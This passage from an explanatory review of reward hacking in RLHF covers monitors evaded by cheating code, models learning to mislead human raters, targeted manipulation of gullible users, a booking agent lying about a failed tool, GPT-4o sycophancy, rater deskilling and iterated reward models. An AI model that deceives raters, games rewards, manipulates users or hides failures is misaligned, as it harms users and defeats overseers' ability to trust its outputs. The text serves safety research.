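where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. If an output is equally likely after every piece of reasoning, the reward is zero. Suppose instead that there are four pairs, and that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and almost zero after the other three. The average is then about 0.2, and the reward is positive because 0.8 is four times as large.

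The method needs no labels and no feedback from a monitor. It focuses on the least informative reasoning, and a constraint limits how far the model can change the output that follows from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving its words new, private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues used hidden tests to decide which programs really worked, and kept the monitor fixed. The retraining results below are averages of five runs. The last column is a control in which training rewarded only longer reasoning, and its values are averages of three runs.

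| | Before | After retraining | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs that the monitor flagged (recall) | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other programs that it flagged (false alarms) | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Programs that really worked (true pass rate) | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |

The reasoning was about as long after retraining as in the control, so length explains little of the rise in recall. The recall and cheating rates together imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the policy cheating less often, because the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats. Those cheats may have been easier to spot than the ones that disappeared, so the higher recall does not prove that the monitor would have caught the original cheats.

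In another experiment, a customer-support model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Retraining reduced its denial rate from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor detected 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before retraining.

Anwar and colleagues leave open whether these gains would survive further training. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues repaired soon relapsed when the flawed tests returned.

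## Human raters misled by the outputs they judge

Like a fixed monitor, a human rater with unchanged standards can become less accurate because the policy has learned to make mistakes the rater accepts. That skill remains in the policy's weights when training ends, and the same answers will mislead a new rater with the same time and tools.

### A steady approval rate

In this invented example, raters check 100 of a model's answers before hard training and 100 after it. They approve 80 each time, but the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. For simplicity, every answer they reject is wrong.

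| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and correct | 72 | 56 |
| Approved but wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 29% | 55% |

The last row is the *false positive rate*, which has nearly doubled. The model's accuracy has fallen from 72% to 56%, but the approval rate has not changed, so correcting it with the raters' old error rates would still give an accuracy of 72%.

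To detect the change, the team needs questions with known answers. Among 50 approved answers to such questions, it should find about 5 wrong ones before training and about 15 after. The answers must come from the current model. A fixed set of old answers exposed Ustaomeroglu and Qu's damaged monitors, but it would not work here because the raters would catch its mistakes as often as before.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

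Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They used two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** Llama-2-7B answered questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming.** Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Raters had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

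The correct labels, or *gold labels*, came from people who had no time limit. Three to five readers had decided the answer to each QuALITY question, and each APPS problem had 34 tests on average.

During training, the reward came from reward models or tests rather than from the raters. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

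Raters then judged answers from each model before and after training. The false positive rates below cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

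Correctness barely improved in any of the three rows. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, relative increases of 59% and 62%. In the first row, raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than guessing between two options.

A change in the raters' standards can't easily explain this. The same people judged both versions without knowing which had produced an answer, and they put at least as much effort into judging the trained one. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained version, depending on the task and reward. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from ten raters and was barely statistically significant.

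The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. The reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to locate.

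Wen and colleagues also trained models with the gold labels as the reward. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The policy therefore could not find most of the right answers, the reward models could not identify them, and training could improve little except how convincing an answer sounded.

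Chandna and colleagues repeated the run that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, though the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

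This rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had similar faults, with about 30% of problem descriptions too long for the model's input. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

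Despite the critique, the experiment still shows that optimisation can produce errors that unchanged raters miss, because the raters accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does this. The rerun also suggests that the danger is greatest when a policy can win approval more easily by persuading raters than by being right. Similarly, Wu and Tang's coding models returned to tampering when honest solutions earned too little reward.

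### Two users in a hundred

Developers can also train on ratings from a model's own users, who have not agreed to check anything. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk with users simulated by other language models. Training then reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated ones.

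In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or drug use. Some users, called *gameable*, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit, while the others gave low ratings. Each user had a short profile, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

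Averages hide this behaviour. A model that gives harmful advice to only 2% of users behaves well in 98% of conversations, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of users whose feedback could be gamed.

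The model could also use clues that had nothing to do with gullibility. In another experiment, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of users who liked red. A reviewer looking only for gullible users would have missed this pattern.

The researchers tried two remedies during training. First, they mixed in conversations from safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful but did better on the standard tests, which made the harm harder to detect.

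Second, they had GPT-4o mini act as a judge and remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the judge worked well everywhere. In a booking task, the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. A model trained without the judge learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Adding the judge stopped this lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The judge missed much of this steering, even though it could see the tool's error and had been told that hiding such errors was deceptive.

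The users' ratings were simulated, and some details were unrealistic, such as a tool that never works. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users.

### Sycophancy in deployed models

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

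Before the launch, the update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it. The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because both depended on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Four days after the rollout began, the company started returning users to the earlier version.

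Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small preference for agreement can grow. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing, and let $\Delta$ be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. Under weak optimisation pressure $b$ (the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient), the chance of agreeing rises by about

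$$b\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the model starts by agreeing with the false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. With $b=0.5$, the formula gives a rise of 4 points, to 24%. The formula is an approximation that fails under stronger pressure, and the exact solution for $b=4$ is 65%. Agreement stays above 20% at every positive value of $b$, so training less hard on the same reward weakens the bias without reversing it. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero and agreement does not rise.

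Shapira and colleagues measured $\Delta$ in public reward models by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then applied best-of-$n$ selection, sycophancy increased with $n$ on those prompts and decreased on the others. A team that looked only at the average over all prompts could therefore miss that the model had become worse on about a third of them.

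They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that shares it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, users' thumbs-up ratings are riskier than ratings from independent contractors.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find real users' conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which could distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

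Some users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them, and ratings given at the time could not reflect that regret. But the higher ratings do not prove that the model misled anyone. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, and they note that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

Models can win approval without being right in ways other than sycophancy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking can make models indifferent to the truth, and gives vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) as examples. A test that checks only whether each statement is true would miss paltering.

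### Giving raters more time and better tools

The raters in these studies may have been misled because they were badly equipped. The QuALITY results give this explanation some support, because readers without a time limit produced the gold labels for the same questions on which raters with three minutes were misled. However, Wen and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the trained model's answers with more time, so we don't know how much of the rise in false positives would have disappeared.

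AI assistance can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that supplied citations to people reviewing debt cases. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and most checks took 24–34% less time. But nobody had trained a model to win these reviewers' approval, so the material was probably easier to judge than output optimised for that approval.

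Misled raters need help most when the assisting model might make the same mistake as the policy. Three studies compared raters' accuracy when the assisting model was right and when it was wrong: *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025, on fact-checking), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The table gives the change in accuracy compared with raters without this help.

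| Study | What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Evidence without a verdict | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | The model's top two answers | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Several candidate answers | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
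| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | Subtasks, usually filled in by the model | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

The first two studies used questions on which the model was unsure. In the second, 61% of participants adopted the model's suggestion even when it was wrong. In the safety study, the gains and losses nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7% with candidate answers and to 64.5% with subtasks. That study did not establish that the assistance caused the differences between conditions. Even so, a team that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that its raters had become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

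How much an assistant misleads raters seems to depend on what it shows them. In the fact-checking study, raters relied too much on the assistant when it displayed its own judgement, but showing them only evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers, also gives raters reasons to doubt a persuasive mistake. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges significantly more accurate, while consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case, made them more confident but no more accurate. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate helped in some cases and did harm in others.

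These studies show that better equipment can improve human judgement, but they did not train a policy on the improved ratings. As with Wong and colleagues' monitors, assisted raters' accuracy before such training may poorly predict how accurately they would judge the trained policy's outputs. Better equipment also does not correct mistaken approvals already in the preference data.

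## Human raters whose own judgement has changed

Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers because the answers had become harder to judge. Working with an AI system can also change the raters themselves. They may pick up the system's mistakes or stop checking carefully, and these habits may persist after they stop using the system. Restoring an earlier copy of the policy does not reverse these changes in the raters.

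### Former users and people who never used the system

A difference between a rater's scores before and after working with a system is poor evidence that the system changed their judgement, because people also tire and improve with practice. A better test is to withdraw the system and compare the scores of its former users with those of people who never used it. If people were randomly assigned to use the system or not, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

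Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give this comparison a formal definition. They study people, such as doctors, who make a series of decisions with advice from an algorithm. In simplified notation, the *skilling effect* at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_{it}(\mathbf{1}^{<t},0)-Y_{it}(\mathbf{0}^{\le t})\big].$$

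Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome of person $i$'s decision at time $t$, for instance 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the outcome if the person had advice on every earlier decision but not on this one, and the second is the outcome if they never had advice. If former users would get 80% of cases right and people who never had advice would get 90%, $\lambda_t$ is −0.1. A negative value means people have lost skill (*deskilling*), and a positive value means they have gained it (*upskilling*).

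Nobody can both use a tool and never use it, so Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns people to always have the tool, never have it, receive it partway through, or lose it partway through. They would estimate $\lambda_t$ by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who have not yet had it, which measures the effect on the first decision without help. Those who lose the tool stay without it until the trial ends, so their later decisions could show whether the effect fades, but the proposed estimate does not use those decisions.

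A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice. The same person then judges some cases with the tool and some without, so any lasting influence of the tool affects both sets. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

### Repeating an AI's errors after it has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran a simple version of this test. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each one showed a fictional disease. The instructions said that a sample was positive if most of its cells were a certain colour. Some participants also saw a recommendation above each image, supposedly from an AI system. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, in which 40% of the cells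 were dark and 60% were light.

An initial experiment with 169 students confirmed that people followed incorrect recommendations. In the second experiment, 100 people judged the 60 images with recommendations and 99 judged them without. Everyone then judged 25 more images without recommendations. The assisted group misjudged 35% of the 40/60 images in the first phase and 18% in the second, compared with 6% and 5% for the unassisted group. The gap between the groups therefore fell from 29 percentage points to 13 when the recommendations stopped.

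In the third experiment, which had 197 participants, the error hardly fell once the recommendations were removed. People who started with the recommendations misjudged 37% of the 40/60 images while they had them and 33% afterwards, and the error did not decline significantly over the 40 unassisted images. A second group worked without help first and misjudged only 7% before seeing any advice. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing them was not enough to prevent the effect.

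Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned the AI's way of classifying the samples, or they may have needed time to get used to looking carefully again. If they only needed time, the effect could pass within minutes. But the final phase also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer however carefully people looked. Former users of the AI classified these images in the direction of its bias more often than other participants did, which suggests that they had learned something from it.

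### Whether a warning helps

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether warnings prevent this. Its third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never had recommendations. The warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the images that the AI always got wrong.

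| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI in first phase, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI in first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the skilling effect for the unwarned group was about −0.18 on these images, averaged over the second phase. Unwarned former users made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned former users did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in the second phase, so the experiment does not establish that the warning had this effect.

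The other two experiments also suggest, though not conclusively, that warnings reduce errors. Among 175 students, those who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong later misjudged 7% of the critical images, compared with 19% for those who read nothing about accuracy, but this difference was not significant either. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the warned group made significantly fewer errors over the two phases together. Warnings did not significantly change how people classified the evenly split images in either experiment. A team could reasonably warn its raters, but it should not assume that warned raters are unaffected.

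### Faces and financial managers

A bias can also grow as it passes from people to an AI system and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

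A new set of 50 people then judged faces alongside the network. On each trial, they gave their own answer before seeing the network's. They answered "sad" 50% of the time at the start and 61% of the time in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. This is a concern for preference data, where raters often disagree.

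The people in this experiment kept seeing the network's answers, so the result shows that they learned its bias but not that they kept it after the answers stopped. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments tested people after the exposure had ended. Its 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed White men 85% of the time. Afterwards, participants chose the White man in 38% of trials, up from 32%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%. The second test came straight after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

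### Less skill and less effort

People who keep their standards can still become worse judges if they lose the ability or the patience to apply them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for both losses in three randomised trials with 1,222 participants, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

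| Task | Correct, former AI users | Correct, no AI | Skipped, former AI users | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The second trial excluded people based on a test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

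How people used the assistant may also matter. In the second trial, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues' results matter for raters because checking a long answer takes effort. A rater who gives up sooner will miss more errors, even if their idea of a good answer has not changed. However, Liu and colleagues did not study rating, and they tested people only minutes after removing the assistant.

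### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence from professional work comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland. In late 2021, four centres there began routinely using AI to detect growths, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

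This before-and-after comparison had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists further objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent examining the colon as they withdrew the instrument. Two other measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

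Other doctors accept the result but dispute what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a piece with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably handles one part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

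In a reply published with that letter, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses and the field now needs rigorous trials with careful control conditions. They also point out that if the doctors in a trial's control group have already lost skill through using AI, the AI will look more helpful than it is. A team that compares affected raters with other affected raters could likewise miss the change in their judgement.

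Some evidence also points against a general loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings of a different colonoscopy study reassuring. Margondai and colleagues note that reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They add that generative AI may differ because it can take over reasoning as well as arithmetic, but they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

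None of these studies followed people whose job is to rate a model's outputs or used systems trained to win the participants' approval, and most tested people within minutes of exposure. The experiments show that AI systems can change human judgement and that some of the change persists briefly after use. It is unknown whether months of rating a policy during training would change raters in the same way, or for how long.

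### Why averaging does not remove a shared shift

If a few raters have changed, a team might hope that the others will outweigh them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show why this fails when the affected raters have all moved in the same direction. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an unaffected rater prefers answer A to answer B. A fraction $f$ of the labels come from affected raters, whose chance of preferring A is higher by $\delta$. In the pooled data, the chance that a label favours A is

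$$\bar p=(1-f)\,p_0+f\,(p_0+\delta)=p_0+f\delta.$$

The number of labels does not appear in the formula. Suppose that unaffected raters are evenly split, 20% of labels come from affected raters, and $\delta$ is 0.15. The pooled preference for A is then 53%, and collecting more labels in the same way only makes the estimate of 53% more precise, even if the raters work independently.

Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar errors. Their labels then provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent labels would, as with Kohli's panel of language models. This makes the estimate less certain but does not change the 3-point shift.

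Training can enlarge such a shift, as it can a small preference for agreement. If a reward model fits the 53% exactly, it scores A 0.12 higher than B. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy for that reward model has odds of A against B that are $e^{0.12/\beta}$ times those of a policy trained on unaffected labels. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

If an AI system had influenced half of a team's raters and raised their error rate by the 18 points seen in Vicente and Matute's unwarned group, the whole team's error rate on similar cases would be 9 points higher. Hiring more raters would not lower it unless a smaller share of the new ones were affected.

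Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed the formula for a different cause. Annotation work sometimes involves disturbing material, high volumes and little support, and their hypothesis, *rater state bias*, is that the strain of the work changes what raters prefer. They suggest that raters under lasting strain may come to favour answers that give immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain altered the preference data behind any model. If the hypothesis is right, the result would be a bias rather than corruption, because it would come from working conditions and not from optimisation.

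They derive five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen, which only someone with access to companies' records of individual raters can check. The other four concern the models trained on the ratings:

- Validation increases mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on distressing prompts.
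- On those prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or redirection.
- When a prompt is on the border between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company may make its model emotionally engaging on purpose, so the prediction about individual raters is the most informative because it directly concerns the proposed cause. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' preferences stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for changes in topic, model and rating instructions.

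### Damage or learning

A change in a rater's judgement may be an improvement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an accurate algorithm, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer. When the same people worked with a biased algorithm, their estimates shifted towards its errors. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a system one believes to be superior can be perfectly rational. Raters who learn this way can still end up with worse judgement if the system is wrong.

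When a task has a right answer, the sign of the skilling effect shows whether people have improved. Asking them is less reliable. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

The skilling effect can still mislead if it is measured on only part of the job, as the idea of skill reallocation suggests. Suppose raters stop checking a model's arithmetic because it is nearly always right, and spend the time on its arguments. They will do worse on a test of arithmetic errors, but their ratings may be better overall. This becomes a problem if the model starts making arithmetic errors that help it score well, because the raters no longer look for them.

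Many preferences can't be checked against a correct answer. Suppose raters who have worked for a year with a model that writes short answers now prefer short answers. They may have found that long answers waste their time, or they may just have got used to the model's style. Giving a second group a model that writes long answers could help distinguish these explanations. If each group comes to prefer the style it saw, familiarity is the likely cause. If both come to prefer short answers, they have probably learned something about the answers.

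In a similar check in Vicente and Matute's follow-up, the AI wrongly reported the disease in healthy samples for some participants and missed it in affected samples for others. How far people followed the AI's errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. People adopted whichever mistake they had seen, so their new judgements depended on the AI they had used rather than the evidence in the samples.

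Even a well-designed comparison can't settle every case. If the true goal is to give people what they want, and a system changes what they want, their old and new preferences define two different goals. A person may learn to enjoy difficult novels or flattery, and may be glad of either change afterwards. Their approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because they are now judging by the changed standard. Their earlier disapproval would also be inconclusive, since people often undervalue things they have not yet learned to appreciate.

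A change in raters' judgement is more suspicious when it raises the score of the system that caused it. But a good system's score can also rise because it has taught raters to recognise good work, so the designers have to decide which preferences count. If they wrote down the standards they wanted, with examples, before training began, they can check whether raters still apply them. If they later decide that the raters' new standards are better, they are changing the true goal, and scores from before and after the change no longer measure the same thing.

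## Reward models retrained on the outputs of the model they score

Raters' choices usually reach the policy through a reward model. This model goes out of date as the policy changes, because it learned from an earlier policy's answers and has seen few examples of what the current one produces. *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model, and the reward rose while image quality fell. The paper attributes this mainly to a lack of labels for the unusual outputs that optimisation leads to, rather than to general inaccuracy in the reward model.

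The usual remedy is to repeat the whole process, which researchers call *iterated RLHF*. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeller chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model on these choices.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, and the next round starts with the answers this policy writes.

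Whether retraining can repair a corrupted reward model depends largely on who or what labels the policy's outputs. If the labeller is a person or program that the policy has not influenced, each round adds new information about the true goal. If the labels come from raters who have adapted to the policy, from the old reward model, or from the policy itself, the new reward model also learns the labeller's errors.

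More rounds do not remove these errors. Reward models usually assume that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores. Suppose A is truly better by 1 point, so a sound labeller would choose it 73% of the time. If the labeller overrates B by 2 points, B appears better by 1 point, and the labeller chooses A only 27% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score B above A, however many labels there are.

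### Four rounds with a sound labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the loop with a fixed labeller. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions for simulating this kind of training. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most set-ups ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, and one had four seeds.

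Each new round required three decisions:

| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Which preference data to use | The newest round's, all rounds' together, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged weights |
| Where to start the policy | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend of the weights from the start and end of the last round |

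The original model had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet trained on any reward.

Retraining worked well when Wolf and colleagues used all the preference data and restarted the policy from the original model each time. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero after the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences with every data option, though using all the data gave the highest scores. Combining reward models was no better than using the newest one when the models were small, but it helped more with larger models.

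The improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. The average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that the two diverged again in every round when the policy moved far enough from its starting point.

The choice of starting policy mattered most for recovery. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same data sampling method, policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. Blending the weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst-affected seeds did not recover.

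Wolf and colleagues say the failure to recover is partly due to a loss of variety. After long optimisation, a policy gives nearly the same answer each time, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to choose between. Restarting from the original model avoids this but discards anything useful the policy has learned.

The gold labeller was a fixed model that set the standard for a good answer, so its labels were as sound in the fourth round as in the first. The lasting damage was therefore in the policy, and possibly in the data it produced, since a policy that repeats itself gives the labeller little to compare. The experiment shows that a policy can fail to recover even when the labels are sound. It did not test the case where the labeller has changed too, as human raters may, and where restarting the policy would not correct the labels.

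### When the loop settles

Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to the theory that Brown and colleagues used for credit models. A reward model is *performatively stable* if developers can train a policy against it, label that policy's answers, refit the reward model and get the same one back. Known theorems guarantee that repeated retraining reaches a stable reward model only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward can make a very different policy the best one.

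A stable reward model can still be wrong if its labels are wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the policy and its evaluator may converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Labels from the old reward model

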